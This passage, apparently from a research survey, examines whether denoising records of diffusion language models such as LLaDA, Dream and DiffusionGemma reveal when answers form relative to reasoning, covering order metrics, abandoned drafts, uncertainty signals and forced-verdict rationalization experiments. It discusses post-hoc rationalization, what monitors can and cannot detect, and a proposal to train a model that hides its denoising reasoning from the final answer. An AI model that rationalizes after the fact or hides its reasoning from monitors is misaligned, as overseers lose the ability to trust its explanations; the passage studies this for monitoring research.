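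With blocks of 32 tokens, both models filled the leftmost mask about half the time, and the average position they filled was about three places to the right of it. The answer appeared at nearly the same step as in strict left-to-right writing. Without blocks, the answer appeared about 60 steps earlier, but Dream wrote only 24 tokens on average, so many of its early answers probably came with little reasoning.

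The blocks therefore prevent most early answers by making the model write much as an autoregressive model does. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found similar losses when they let the sampler commit every token with at least 90% confidence. Removing the blocks lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 76.4% to 54.6% for LLaDA and from 81.7% to 35.6% for Dream.

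He and colleagues traced these early answers to how the model's confidence varies across an empty canvas. Confidence is high near the start, where the model can continue from the prompt, and near the end, where responses usually finish in a standard format. A sampler that fills the most confident positions first therefore works inwards from both ends and fills the middle last. The answer usually comes at the end, so the model may commit to it because the format is predictable rather than because it has worked out the number. When He and colleagues made the sampler fill in the answer last, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 62.3%. When they also made it write the inputs to each calculation before the result, accuracy reached 72.0%.

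Temperature seems unrelated to order, but it can even reverse it. Dream has no blocks by default, but at its default temperature of 0.1 it wrote its solution to a GSM8K problem roughly from left to right. When He and colleagues set the temperature to zero, it wrote from right to left, with room for only a three-token fragment of an answer. At 0.1, the sampler ranks positions by probabilities that the temperature has sharpened. At zero, it ranks them by the raw probabilities, which were highest for the end-of-text tokens at the far end. He and colleagues traced this for only one problem.

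Many developers lower the model's confidence in end-of-text tokens so that these tokens don't fill the canvas. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, switching off this adjustment raised LLaDA's answer-first rate on GSM8K from 17% to 77%. The 77% is based on only 22 responses, because the researchers excluded the roughly nine in ten that contained essentially nothing but an answer.

A monitor would need the sampler's settings, the canvas length and the prompt before treating an early answer as a warning sign.

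### Measuring how far the writing departs from reading order

The order gap concerns only the answer. To describe the order of the whole text, several studies use Kendall's τ, which compares the order of commitment with the order of reading. It considers every pair of tokens and counts the pairs in which the sampler committed the left one first (C) and those in which it committed the right one first (D):

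τ = (C − D) / P

where P is the total number of pairs. A text written strictly from left to right scores 1, and one written from right to left scores −1.

The five tokens of "12 - 5 = 7" form ten pairs. In the first diffusion run described earlier, the model wrote the minus and equals signs, then the 12 and the 5, then the 7. Five pairs are in reading order, three are reversed, and two are tied because the model wrote both tokens in the same step. The score is (5 − 3)/10 = 0.2. In the run where the model wrote the 7 first, then the two signs, then the other numbers, one pair is in reading order, seven are reversed, and two are tied, so the score is −0.6.

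A variant called τ_b corrects for ties by dividing by √(P × (P − T)) instead of P, where T is the number of tied pairs. This changes the two scores to 0.22 and −0.67.

The first run scores only 0.2 although the model did all of its working before the answer. A high score can also be misleading. Suppose a model commits the last of 256 tokens, the answer, first and then writes the other 255 from left to right. Only 255 of the 32,640 pairs are reversed, so τ is about 0.98 even though the answer came before everything else. The score measures the general direction of writing, so finding out whether the reasoning preceded the answer still requires checking when the answer was committed.

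### DiffusionGemma's order

Asaria and colleagues calculated τ_b for 100 DiffusionGemma responses in each of six kinds of task. They logged each call in which the sampler accepted tokens and used the first call that accepted each position. For comparison, they also calculated the τ_b each response would have had if the model had written it in left-to-right blocks of 16 tokens.

| Task | τ_b | τ_b for blocks of 16 | Tokens per call | Pairs committed in the same call |
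|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.51 | 0.96 | 25.5 | 28% |
| Completing code | 0.43 | 0.94 | 23.0 | 49% |
| Writing code from a description | 0.60 | 0.96 | 19.8 | 19% |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 0.41 | 5.8 | 50% |
| Open-ended requests | 0.50 | 0.96 | 12.6 | 11% |
| JSON (a structured data format) | −0.04 | 0.75 | 8.5 | 72% |

DiffusionGemma tends to produce text in reading order in every task except JSON, but it follows that order much less closely than a model that writes in small blocks. The block score for factual answers is probably low because these answers are short enough to fit into one or two blocks. JSON has a rigid layout of brackets and field names, so a model may be able to place many tokens without knowing what comes before them.

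These scores can't capture the order of tokens committed in the same call, and in most of the tasks the sampler committed about 13 to 26 tokens per call. For JSON, nearly three-quarters of the pairs are tied. When a calculation and its result arrive in the same call, a reader can't tell from the log which came first. With an autoregressive model, the order of the written tokens is always clear.

The score also depends on how finely researchers measure the order. Asaria and colleagues divided the maths responses into stretches of equal length and dated each stretch by the first of its tokens to appear. The score was 0.59 with stretches of 4 tokens and rose steadily to 0.91 with stretches of 64. So DiffusionGemma starts on the parts of a solution mostly in reading order, but jumps around within each part. The researchers had first used only stretches of 16 and concluded that the model worked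 in blocks of that size. They withdrew this conclusion when the score showed no sudden rise at 16.

Padding can distort the result even more. When a response doesn't fill the canvas, the sampler commits the end-of-text tokens at the far end very early. Counting these tokens gives a score of about −0.9, as though the model wrote backwards. All the scores in the table exclude these tokens.

Reversals, in which DiffusionGemma replaces a token it has accepted, matter less. They make the first acceptance an imperfect guide to when a position settled, but the score for maths responses without reversals was 0.58, close to the overall 0.51.

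### Non-linear models that write mostly in order

*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied LLaDA2-flash, a 100-billion-parameter model that generates text in blocks. The model could write in any order within a block, but τ was still above 0.8 for maths, reasoning and code. It was lower for language-understanding and agent tasks. The tokens the model committed together were mostly line breaks, punctuation, formatting symbols and stock phrases, which carry little of the reasoning.

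The order became less regular in the final block of a response, where the model often wrote the end-of-text token first and then filled in the text before it. Answers usually appear in that block too, so a high average regularity for the whole response could hide the irregular ordering that matters most to a monitor.

These scores aren't directly comparable with those for DiffusionGemma, because the two studies treat ties differently and the models commit different numbers of tokens at a time. Both sets of scores still suggest that the models tend to commit tokens in reading order on maths and code.

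*Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) suggests why samplers often fill in text from left to right. A model's confidence is usually highest for the token next to existing text and falls with distance. A sampler that picks the position with the highest confidence will therefore tend to pick the leftmost mask. Filling that mask raises the model's confidence about the next one, and the process repeats. Occasionally the same rule fills the canvas from the end backwards.

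Puzzles without a natural reading order are the clearest exception. Zhong and colleagues found that diffusion models tend to fill in the easier cells of a Sudoku first. Horvitz and colleagues found that Dream solved small Sudoku puzzles with 61.3% accuracy without blocks, compared with 44.5% with blocks of eight and 17.3% when writing strictly left to right. Both models did worse on maths and code without blocks.

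Most practical systems work in blocks, according to Zhong and colleagues, and many began as autoregressive models. So although these models can reason in the "non-linear" way that Huang and colleagues describe, with the usual settings they write ordinary maths and code in something much closer to reading order. The finished text is therefore a better guide to the order of writing than the theory suggests, and a record of that order adds less information.

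### Does difficulty change the order?

*Beyond Surface Reasoning* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) argues that hard problems push diffusion models towards left-to-right writing. When each reasoning step depends on the one before, the model is uncertain about later steps at first, so a confidence-based sampler fills them in later. On problems simple enough to answer directly, the paper found that over 47% of answers appeared in the first 30% of the denoising steps. Given x² + 2x + 1 = 0, for instance, a model might write x = −1 within a few denoising steps and fill in the working later. On harder problems, the answers appeared later and the writing looked more autoregressive.

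The choice of models may explain part of this. TraDo, one of the two models whose order they plotted, belongs to a group that Zhong and colleagues say typically starts from autoregressive weights and often uses small blocks.

*Thinking Out of Order* provides a more controlled test. The researchers hid several numbers in a long passage and asked LLaDA to combine them using a given formula. They told the model to put the answer before the reasoning in its response, and compared its confidence-based sampler with one restricted to writing from left to right. The table gives the step, out of 256, by which the whole answer had appeared.

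| Formula | Left to right | By confidence |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10 | 10 |
| X + Y − Z | 10 | 13 |
| (X + Y) × Z | 12 | 63 |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 13 | 203 |

LLaDA left harder answers until later, although they came first in the finished text. The layout would suggest that the model answered before it reasoned, but a record of the order in which it generated the text would show that it didn't. LLaDA still got only 1 of 109 problems right on the hardest formula.

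*Answer First, Reason Later* seems to support the opposite conclusion. The share of answer-first responses rose from 36.4% at the easiest level of MATH-500 to 92.2% at the hardest. On GSM8K, it rose from 4.5% to 41.1% as the number of solution steps increased.

The two findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues looked at when the answer appeared in the run, whereas the order gap compares its timing with that of the reasoning. On GSM8K, answers to harder problems appeared slightly later, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the timing of the reasoning. A hard problem may delay the reasoning much more than the answer. The comparison with the reasoning matters more for a monitor, and it does not establish that models reason first on hard problems.

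### Confident tokens that come too soon

Delaying uncertain tokens works only if the model is uncertain when it ought to be. In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) tested this with long additions, where the correct order of work is known. In 2,995 + 1,006, the last digits add up to 11 and produce a carry. The next two columns each add up to 9 and pass the carry along, which changes the first digit of the answer from 3 to 4. A model that looks only at the first few columns would write 3.

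Such long chains of carries are rare in ordinary sums, so a model can learn to guess confidently from nearby columns. On 200 additions with chains of 28 columns, the base version of LLaDA got 8.5% wrong when it wrote the most confident digits first. The same model solved all of them when it had to write from the last digit to the first, so the errors came from the order.

When a small model that Kim and No trained committed to a wrong digit, most of the chain was typically still masked. Training methods that favour confident positions made such errors more than ten times as common.

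Addition is best done from right to left, so a high τ would be a bad sign here. A record can show that a model wrote a result before the digits it depends on, but only to someone who knows the dependencies. These are easy to work out for a sum, but an argument in prose may have several reasonable orders, and a monitor would have to judge which statements the conclusion needed.

### When the answer appears and when the model computes it

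All of these studies log when a token became visible, which may be well after the network computed it, as in the pens example. He and colleagues found that a single pass can produce a whole calculation, such as 1300 + 130 = 1430. If the sampler then commits the result one step after the inputs, the log shows an order that the network may not have followed.

This matters most for samplers that enforce an order. Under frontier gating, none of LLaDA's 249 logged responses on MATH-500 was answer-first, compared with 73.9% without it. But gating limits only what the sampler writes, and the network could have favoured the same answer from the start, before the sampler reached that position. Developers who use blocks to improve accuracy therefore also remove the most visible sign of post-hoc rationalization, whether or not they have changed how the model reaches its answers.

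Not every early answer is a guess. By step 10 of the glasses problem, LLaDA had processed the whole question ten times. In the formula experiment, when the left-to-right sampler made LLaDA commit its answer before writing any reasoning, 47.2% of the answers were right, compared with 64.0% when the reasoning came first. The accuracy of the autoregressive Qwen2.5 fell from 91.8% with the reasoning first to 29.4% with the answer first. Many of the formulas were simple sums that need no written working, and the two models differ in training as well as design. LLaDA may also have used the masked positions to work on the problem before it wrote anything there. We can't tell from the order of commitment which of these explanations are right, but the probabilities saved at each step may help.

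## What intermediate steps show that the finished text leaves out

The probabilities saved at each step show which tokens a diffusion model favoured before its text was final. Engels and colleagues built a viewer for these probabilities to study how DiffusionGemma builds up a response. It displays the most likely token at every position, the probability of a chosen token across the canvas, and the leading candidates at each step. They found that DiffusionGemma works in several ways that an autoregressive model can't and that the finished text doesn't reveal.

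The researchers chose the most interesting examples they came across, and they list how often each behaviour occurs as an open question. The examples therefore show what a denoising record can contain, but not how much a reader would gain from a typical one.

### Length before wording

Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After the first denoising step, the model gave nearly 100% probability to end-of-text padding at every position beyond 55. Its predictions for many of the words before that point were still uncertain. The finished response was 50 tokens long.

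The same probabilities give an estimate of the length at any step:

expected length = Σ (1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that position i contains padding, and the sum covers the whole canvas. On a canvas of five positions with padding probabilities of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 1, the expected length is 3.1 tokens. When the researchers varied the number of sentences they asked for, the estimate after one step closely tracked the actual length. Two steps later it was almost exact.

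The finished text doesn't show that the model settled the length of the response before the wording. This could matter for reasoning, because a model that fixes its length too early may not have enough room to work through the problem. However, the prompt asked for a certain number of sentences, and a person could guess the approximate length of a two-sentence answer without knowing any biology, so an accurate early estimate doesn't show that the model has planned what to write.

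### The count that changed from 9 to 8

When DiffusionGemma counted the squares between 400 and 800 in the earlier example, it gave its corrected answer of 8 a much higher probability than it had given 9. In the finished text, the correct answer appears above the reasoning, so a reader couldn't tell that the model had first favoured 9 or that it settled the answer last.

The change of digit doesn't show why the model replaced the 9. There are eight squares from 21² = 441 to 28² = 784, but 400 is 20², so 9 is the right count if "between" includes the endpoints. The model may have miscounted at first, or counted correctly and then changed its reading of the question.

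DiffusionGemma doesn't always correct itself. In some runs, it fixed an early answer and the words around it before the reasoning had settled. This was common when a different answer would have needed more or fewer tokens, because the model would have had to move all the text that followed. Engels and colleagues suggest that the model may be able to correct an answer only while it is still uncertain. If so, a reader could check the record of intermediate steps for answers that became certain before the reasoning did. The finished text would show at most that the answer and the reasoning disagree.

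### Code before comments

Another prompt asked for a Python function that returns the longest contiguous subarray (an unbroken stretch) of a list of integers. DiffusionGemma first wrote its introductory sentence, the function's name and the markers around the code, and then the main loop. It filled in the comments and the variables that track the result after the loop, although they come earlier in the function. Engels and colleagues saw the same pattern with many other coding prompts.

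In the finished program, a comment above a loop looks like a plan for the loop. The intermediate steps show that the model wrote the comment after the loop, so it may only describe code that was already there. That makes the comment weaker evidence of why the model chose a particular method. The order isn't conclusive, though, because the model may already have had the gist of the comment while writing the loop. A comment written last can also be accurate, as human programmers' often are.

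Engels and colleagues see a risk that if future models work this way much more, their chains of thought could stop reading like ordinary explanations. People would then have to work out which parts helped produce which others. They could at least start from the order in which the predictions settled.

### A word without a place

DiffusionGemma sometimes settles on a word before settling on its position. Engels and colleagues call this token smearing. They asked the model for a function that classifies sequences of balanced brackets, so the description at the top was almost certain to mention brackets. For several steps, the token "bracket" had some probability across a large part of that description before it settled into its final positions. The newline token was spread even more widely.

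Smearing shows a reader which content the model was likely to include before it had a sentence to put it in. The finished text shows only where each word ended up. Smearing did not appear when Engels and colleagues asked the model for a Collatz sequence, in which each even number is halved and each odd number is tripled and increased by 1. The model couldn't predict more than one number ahead in that sequence. Smearing might therefore help distinguish text that a model can predict immediately from text that it has to work out step by step, though the researchers didn't test it for this purpose.

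The pattern can be hard to interpret. A description of bracket matching is likely to use the word several times, so high probabilities at neighbouring positions could mean that a single use of the word has no fixed position yet, or that the model predicts it more than once.

### Two versions of a sentence at once

Before DiffusionGemma arrived at a count of 9 squares, it gave about equal probability to a one-digit and a two-digit answer, with 12 as the leading two-digit guess. A second digit moves everything after it one place to the right. For example, the two versions might begin as follows.

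| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit version | 9 | square | numbers | between |
| Two-digit version | 1 | 2 | square | numbers |

When both versions were about equally likely, the top tokens could read "9 square square numbers", which looks like a mistake. A reader could reconstruct both versions from the top two candidates at each position, because the versions share the same words, shifted by one place. One step later, the model had settled on a single digit, and the two-digit version had almost no probability left. The finished text doesn't show that 12 was ever a candidate.

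Engels and colleagues call this sequence smearing. In their example the two versions differ mainly in spacing, and they found no convincing case of two full sentences with quite different meanings. The palindrome found in August 2026 comes closer to such a case, because "All for one and one for all" gained probability while the canvas still showed a sentence about leaves. When two candidate sentences share few words, it is much harder to tell from the record which tokens belong together.

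Competing candidates are easier to see in diffusion models that generate video. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, decoded such a model's prediction of the finished video at each denoising step. In one task, the early predictions showed a robot taking both the upper and lower routes through a maze, and the upper route later faded. They found competing candidates in 72% of the 200 examples they inspected by hand. Each decoded video is only the model's current estimate of the result, so overlapping images could simply reflect uncertainty. The researchers doubt that this explains everything, because the candidates were coherent attempts at the task and appeared more often in a model trained for reasoning.

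### A digit that disappears

In the last DiffusionGemma example, the number sequence described earlier, an intermediate result is missing from the finished text. The model had to replace any final digit 3 with "Gold". The sequence was similar to the Fibonacci numbers, where 5, 8, 13, 21 would become 5, 8, 1Gold, 21. The model would still need 13 to work out 21.

When DiffusionGemma succeeded, it often replaced the 3 only after the later numbers had stopped changing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro can't do the task without a chain of thought, which suggests that DiffusionGemma used the denoising steps as a scratchpad.

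Of all the examples, this is the best evidence that a monitor might need the record, but it is still limited. Anyone who has the prompt can turn each "Gold" back into a 3 and check the sums, so little information is lost. Engels and colleagues describe the 3 as causally necessary, but they report no experiment that changed it to see whether the later numbers changed too. The network might have computed those numbers without using the digit on the canvas.

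Some runs failed because "Gold" rose to second or third place among the candidates but never overtook the 3. In these runs, the finished text contains an error, and only the saved probabilities show that the correct replacement ranked near the top.

It would be more worrying if a model overwrote reasoning that nobody could recover from the prompt. Engels and colleagues don't report such a case in DiffusionGemma. They propose training a version that reasons strategically during denoising and keeps that reasoning out of its final answer, so researchers can study the problem under controlled conditions.

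The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* cites the audit by Engels and colleagues as evidence that the model preserves "algorithmic transparency". This overstates the audit's findings, since they say they understand only some of the ways the model works.

### Correct answers that don't survive

A record of the intermediate steps can contain abandoned answers even when the sampler never changes a committed token. At each step, LLaDA predicts a complete draft, and the sampler discards most of it. *Time Is a Feature* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extracted the answer from every draft. In one maths problem, the draft at step 55 of 64 gave the correct answer, 25, but the finished text gave 2.

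They compared how often LLaDA's final answer was correct with how often at least one draft was correct. They also tried choosing the answer by a weighted vote among the drafts, with later drafts counting more. The Countdown task in the table requires the model to combine given numbers to reach a target number.

| Task | Canvas length | Final answer correct | Correct in some draft | Correct after voting |
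|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 128 | 68.5% | 80.5% | 70.1% |
| GSM8K | 512 | 78.2% | 80.3% | 78.9% |
| MATH-500 | 128 | 27.4% | 40.2% | 28.4% |
| MATH-500 | 512 | 35.8% | 47.2% | 36.2% |
| Countdown | 128 | 20.3% | 28.1% | 25.0% |

On GSM8K with the short canvas, the record contained a correct answer for an extra 12% of the questions. But someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which draft to trust, and a model that tries several answers will sometimes get one right by luck. Voting recovered only 1.6 of those 12 percentage points. When every draft had an equal vote, accuracy fell slightly, to 68.0%.

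How much the answer changes between intermediate drafts gives some indication of whether it is correct. Wang and colleagues grouped LLaDA's drafts by answer and calculated the entropy of the groups, which rises as the answers vary. Entropy was generally lower for questions that LLaDA got right than for those it got wrong.

### Estimating uncertainty from one run

Programs can use such patterns without anyone reading the drafts. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (Amador Díaz López, 2026) tested whether one run can predict how much the model's answer will vary across repeated runs. It used two versions each of LLaDA and Dream. Each version answered 100 questions from each of four datasets, with 20 runs per question, for a total of 32,000 runs.

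For each run, Amador Díaz López measured how much of the final output was already in place at four points, from 25% to 90% of the way through. A simple classifier used the four numbers from one run to predict whether the other 19 runs would produce more than one answer. A reader can't tell this from the finished text of one run, because it contains only one answer.

The classifier's AUROC was 0.854. This is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question on which the runs disagree than to a randomly chosen one on which they agree, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that used only the identity of the model and dataset scored 0.753, so information from the run itself added 0.101.

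Runs almost always agreed when the output converged early, but late convergence was only weak evidence of disagreement. In 418 of the 419 cases where the output was mostly in place early, at least 90% of the runs gave the same answer. The runs also agreed to this extent in 1,013 of the 1,181 cases where the output settled later.

The result is weaker evidence about reasoning than the number of runs might suggest. When an output is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer, the measure shows only when the sampler filled that position. The link between early convergence and agreement was weaker for longer outputs and was not significant on GSM8K. The study also left out models that can revise committed tokens, such as DiffusionGemma.

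Convergence also did not guarantee a correct answer. In 78 cases (4.9%), the output settled early and the runs agreed, but the answer was wrong. In 77 of these, all 20 runs gave the same wrong answer. A monitor that treated stability as a sign of sound reasoning would miss these errors.

Running the model several times is still a good alternative when there is enough compute. With five runs, the final answers alone predicted disagreement with an AUROC of 0.891, and adding the measurements from the denoising steps raised it by 0.040.

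Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, used the record to predict which responses were wrong or of poor quality. They tested four models, including DiffusionGemma. One of their best simple measures was the model's confidence in each token when the sampler committed it:

uncertainty = −(1/L) · Σ log p(token i at the step when the sampler committed it)

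where L is the number of tokens. A token committed at 90% probability adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one committed at 40% adds about 0.92.

They scored each measure by discarding the most uncertain responses, up to half of them, and checking the quality of the rest. Discarding at random would score 0, and discarding in the ideal order would score 1. On a later version of LLaDA, commitment confidence averaged 0.33 over eight datasets. The best existing method that needed no training data scored 0.36, but it had to generate and compare many answers to each question. Combining commitment confidence with the difference between the drafts and the final answer came close to the best sampling methods, with about a hundredth of the extra running time.

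Other signals were weaker. Counting how often the model's top prediction changed scored 0.17 on average. It scored 0.02 on MMLU's multiple-choice questions because the model answered in one step, leaving no earlier predictions to compare.

It isn't clear that any of this gives diffusion models an advantage. Many established methods estimate uncertainty from an autoregressive model's token probabilities. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that these methods did poorly when applied directly to diffusion models, so their new measures partly make up for that loss. They didn't compare their results with those of an autoregressive model.

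*DeMTS* (2026) uses more of the record than the simpler measures do. It treats the entropy at every position and step as a set of time series, and a trained detector uses these to estimate the probability that a response contains false or unsupported statements. Like the simpler measures, this can help a person find doubtful responses, but it doesn't explain why the model went wrong.

### Features inside the network

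Researchers can examine what the network computes within a step with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express a model's activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They can often match a feature to a recognizable concept.

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features each on six layers of Dream and LLaDA. A language model described each feature after seeing the tokens that activated it most. To test each description, a second model used it to predict which new passages would activate the feature.

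To test whether the features influence the output, the researchers strengthened one feature at every denoising step and measured how much more strongly the text expressed the matching concept. In the deepest layer they tested in Dream, the increase was 0.33 on a scale where 1 is typically the maximum, compared with 0.03 in the autoregressive Qwen2.5. In most of the shallower layers, the two models scored about the same. Strengthening a feature in a diffusion model changes the whole passage repeatedly, so a larger effect doesn't necessarily mean that the model's features are easier to understand.

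The features also reveal changes that the canvas doesn't show. The researchers compared three versions of Dream on 800 GSM8K questions. One filled positions in random order and got 8% of the questions right. The other two filled the most confident positions first and got 56% and 59%. In those two, the features at masked positions changed a good deal early on and then settled before any token appeared there. After the sampler had fixed a token, features in the deep layers at that position continued to change, so an unchanged word on the canvas doesn't mean that the network has stopped computing there.

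Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, used sparse autoencoders to measure when general properties of a text form during denoising. In MDLM, a small research model, the features for topic had completed half their growth 2% of the way through denoising, and those for sentiment by 23%. In Dream, topic, sentiment and style all emerged in the last quarter, perhaps because Dream began as an autoregressive model. Steering a property mainly while it was forming damaged text quality less than steering it equally at every step, which supports the measured timings. But these properties are much broader than a step in an argument, and their timings don't show when a model reaches a conclusion.

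Probes, which are simpler tools, give similar results. In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) trained probes on LLaDA's activations and found that they recovered broad linguistic labels more easily than exact words throughout denoising. The activations can therefore indicate what kind of word is coming without identifying the word. Lu based this on three runs and doesn't claim it holds for diffusion models in general.

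Researchers may not have to build such tools from scratch for each diffusion model. The August 2026 study that found most of Gemma 4's probes work on DiffusionGemma also tested steering. The researchers identified directions in Gemma 4's activations for 11 concepts, such as happiness, and added each direction to DiffusionGemma's activations or subtracted it. A judge shown both resulting texts without labels could usually tell which had the concept added. This may work only because DiffusionGemma's developers made it from Gemma 4, and a diffusion model trained from scratch might need its own tools.

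Even with working tools, it can be hard to trace a concept to its source. The same researchers used a method that translates an activation into the tokens it tends to promote. On some problems, it detected a number at an earlier position than the one where the number appeared. Because information can come from either side of a position on the canvas, finding a concept there doesn't show where it came from.

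## Experiments that alter the reasoning or the answer

A denoising record shows when a diffusion model wrote its answer, but not whether the answer depended on the reasoning, because the model may have worked out the answer before writing it. Researchers test for this dependence by changing the reasoning or the answer and checking what happens to the other.

A question can affect the answer directly or through the reasoning the model writes. In post-hoc rationalization, nearly all of the effect is direct. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) separates the two routes with causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a hint's effect on the answer passes through reasoning that never mentions the hint. Studies of diffusion models have mostly used a simpler method, in which they fix part of the canvas and let the model fill in the rest.

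### Fixing part of the canvas

Masked diffusion models suit these experiments because they learn to fill any set of masked positions from any set of visible ones. A researcher can write an answer at the end of the sequence and have the model fill in the reasoning before it, or fix the reasoning and have the model fill in the answer.

Autoregressive models can do only the second of these easily. For a question q, reasoning r and answer a, the probability of the reasoning given the answer is

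p(r | q, a) = p(r | q) · p(a | q, r) / p(a | q)

An autoregressive model can calculate both terms in the numerator for a given piece of reasoning. But it can't directly sample reasoning from the distribution on the left, because it writes r before a. A researcher would have to generate many chains of thought and keep those that reach the chosen answer, or put the answer in the prompt, which changes the question.

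Horvitz and colleagues fixed known answers at the end of the canvas and had LLaDA fill in the reasoning. One problem asks how far someone travels by running at 6 miles per hour for 20 minutes and walking at 2 miles per hour for 30 minutes. LLaDA first calculated the walk as 2 miles and answered 4. With the correct answer, 3, fixed in place, it correctly added 2 miles of running and 1 mile of walking. Training LLaDA's base version on such text improved its accuracy on school arithmetic by 14.9%, compared with 13.4% for working written by people.

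Reasoning that a model writes to fit an answer can therefore be correct and useful, so a reader can't identify post-hoc rationalization by looking for poor arguments.

### Delaying and forcing a verdict

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) tested LLaDA on 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. Each prompt contained a claim and evidence about it, and the model had to give a verdict (supported or refuted) and a short justification. The output was 64 tokens long, which left about 48 for the justification.

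LLaDA settled on a verdict within the first few denoising steps, even when prompted to put the justification first. Its accuracy was 86.2% when the verdict came first in the text and 89.0% when the justification came first. Devasier then prevented the sampler from fixing the verdict until the model had written a set fraction of the remaining text.

| Share of the text written before the verdict | Accuracy |
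|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The shortest delay did no harm, probably because the first 10 to 16 tokens were mostly formatting. With longer delays, LLaDA often favoured the correct verdict at first, then switched to the wrong one as the justification grew. Devasier's reported accuracies for each kind of claim imply that about 71% of the claims were false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would do about as well as LLaDA did with the longest delay.

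This seems to conflict with *Answer First, Reason Later*, where delaying the answer to an arithmetic problem raised accuracy. The delay corrected 4.5% of LLaDA's answers and made 1.2% wrong, compared with 18.0% and 3.6% for Dream. The tasks differ in how much the written text can help. The arithmetic problems needed working, and the canvas had 280 positions for it. The fact-checking prompt already contained the evidence, so a 48-token justification had little to add and could introduce mistakes. Devasier also didn't test the effect of delaying some other token, so part of the loss may come from disturbing the sampler's usual order.

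In the next experiment, Devasier wrote the wrong verdict onto the canvas and had LLaDA fill in the justification. Another language model classified the results:

- In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the forced verdict and supported the correct one.
- In 37%, it defended the wrong verdict with faulty logic.
- In 13%, it invented facts.
- In 6%, it failed in some other way.

Devasier counts the last three groups, 56% in total, as rationalization. One example involved the true claim that Amy Coney Barrett joined the US Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. LLaDA justified rejecting it by stating that the date was wrong and that the Senate had confirmed her on September 26, but the evidence contained no dates.

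A reader could notice the contradictions in the first group from the finished text alone, but would have to check the justification against the evidence to catch the invented date.

Devasier also tested the opposite direction by fixing these flawed justifications on the canvas, masking words that gave the verdict away, such as "true" and "supported", and having LLaDA fill in only the verdict. Accuracy was 57.3% with the flawed justifications and 97.1% with those that human fact-checkers had written for the dataset.

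The text clearly affected the verdict, but these figures exaggerate how much a typical justification matters. The fact-checkers wrote their justifications to explain the correct verdict, so the text often nearly states it. Masking also removed most of the clues from justifications that support a claim, but left words like "hoax" in those that reject one. LLaDA followed justifications against a claim 85.6% of the time and justifications for a claim only 26.6% of the time. As a result, it got only 17.2% of the true claims right.

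*RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, defines faithfulness using two similar checks. The reasoning must be consistent with the answer, and inserting contrary reasoning must change the position the model argues for or its answer. LLaDA's justification of a forced verdict can pass the consistency check even though the justification did not influence the verdict.

### How an early verdict can still depend on the text

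LLaDA commits its verdict before it has written much of the justification, yet the justification can change the verdict. Both can be true because they concern different situations. In an ordinary run, the model chooses a verdict from the claim and the evidence:

p(verdict | claim, evidence)

When Devasier fixes or delays part of the output, the model chooses from a canvas that also contains a justification:

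p(verdict | claim, evidence, justification)

LLaDA can't change a committed token, so in an ordinary run, text written after the verdict can't have caused it, though the model's internal predictions for the masked justification may have influenced it. The experiments show only that the written justification would have affected the verdict if it had come first.

The same distinction applies to autoregressive models. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each model and task, they trained a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The probes achieved an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of the 15 model-task pairs across three of the tasks. They did worse on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the models most.

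Cox and colleagues then replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this changed no more than a fifth of the answers. But when they instead inserted reasoning for the opposite answer on questions about anachronisms, every model changed its answer more than half the time. These models didn't need written reasoning to answer the questions, but misleading reasoning could change their answers.

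The researchers also found an equivalent of the forced verdict outside diffusion models, by pushing the model's activations towards the wrong answer while it wrote. The model sometimes invented facts, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, and sometimes listed true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Diffusion makes forced rationalization easier to produce, because researchers can write the verdict on the canvas without access to the model's activations.

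### When new evidence arrives partway through

If a model's reasoning influences its answer, old reasoning could stop the model from using new information. Liao and Li (2026) tested this in *The Answer Is Not the State* with Dream, LLaDA and iLLaDA, using 150 multiple-choice questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require combining several facts. The canvas had a reserved space for evidence, 64 positions for reasoning and one for the answer. The prompt also suggested a wrong answer and told the model to check it.

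Each run had 32 denoising steps. The researchers inserted evidence at step 20, after every model had committed its answer. At step 24, they left the canvas alone, masked the answer again, or masked both the answer and the reasoning. In the two cases with masking, the sampler then filled in any missing reasoning before the answer.

The evidence was either the correct supporting passage, the same passage with the right answer replaced by the wrong one, or a message saying that no evidence was available. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models.

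| Evidence | Canvas left alone | Answer masked | Answer and reasoning masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41.3% | 55.6% | 96.7% |
| None available | 41.3% | 42.0% | 33.6% |
| False | 41.3% | 37.1% | 8.7% |

When only the answer was masked, the old reasoning usually led the models to the same answer. When given correct evidence, they repeated their earlier answer 71.8% of the time, compared with 43.3% when they also rewrote the reasoning.

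Rewriting more text might have improved the answers even without new information. To allow for this, Liao and Li subtracted the change that occurred when no evidence was available:

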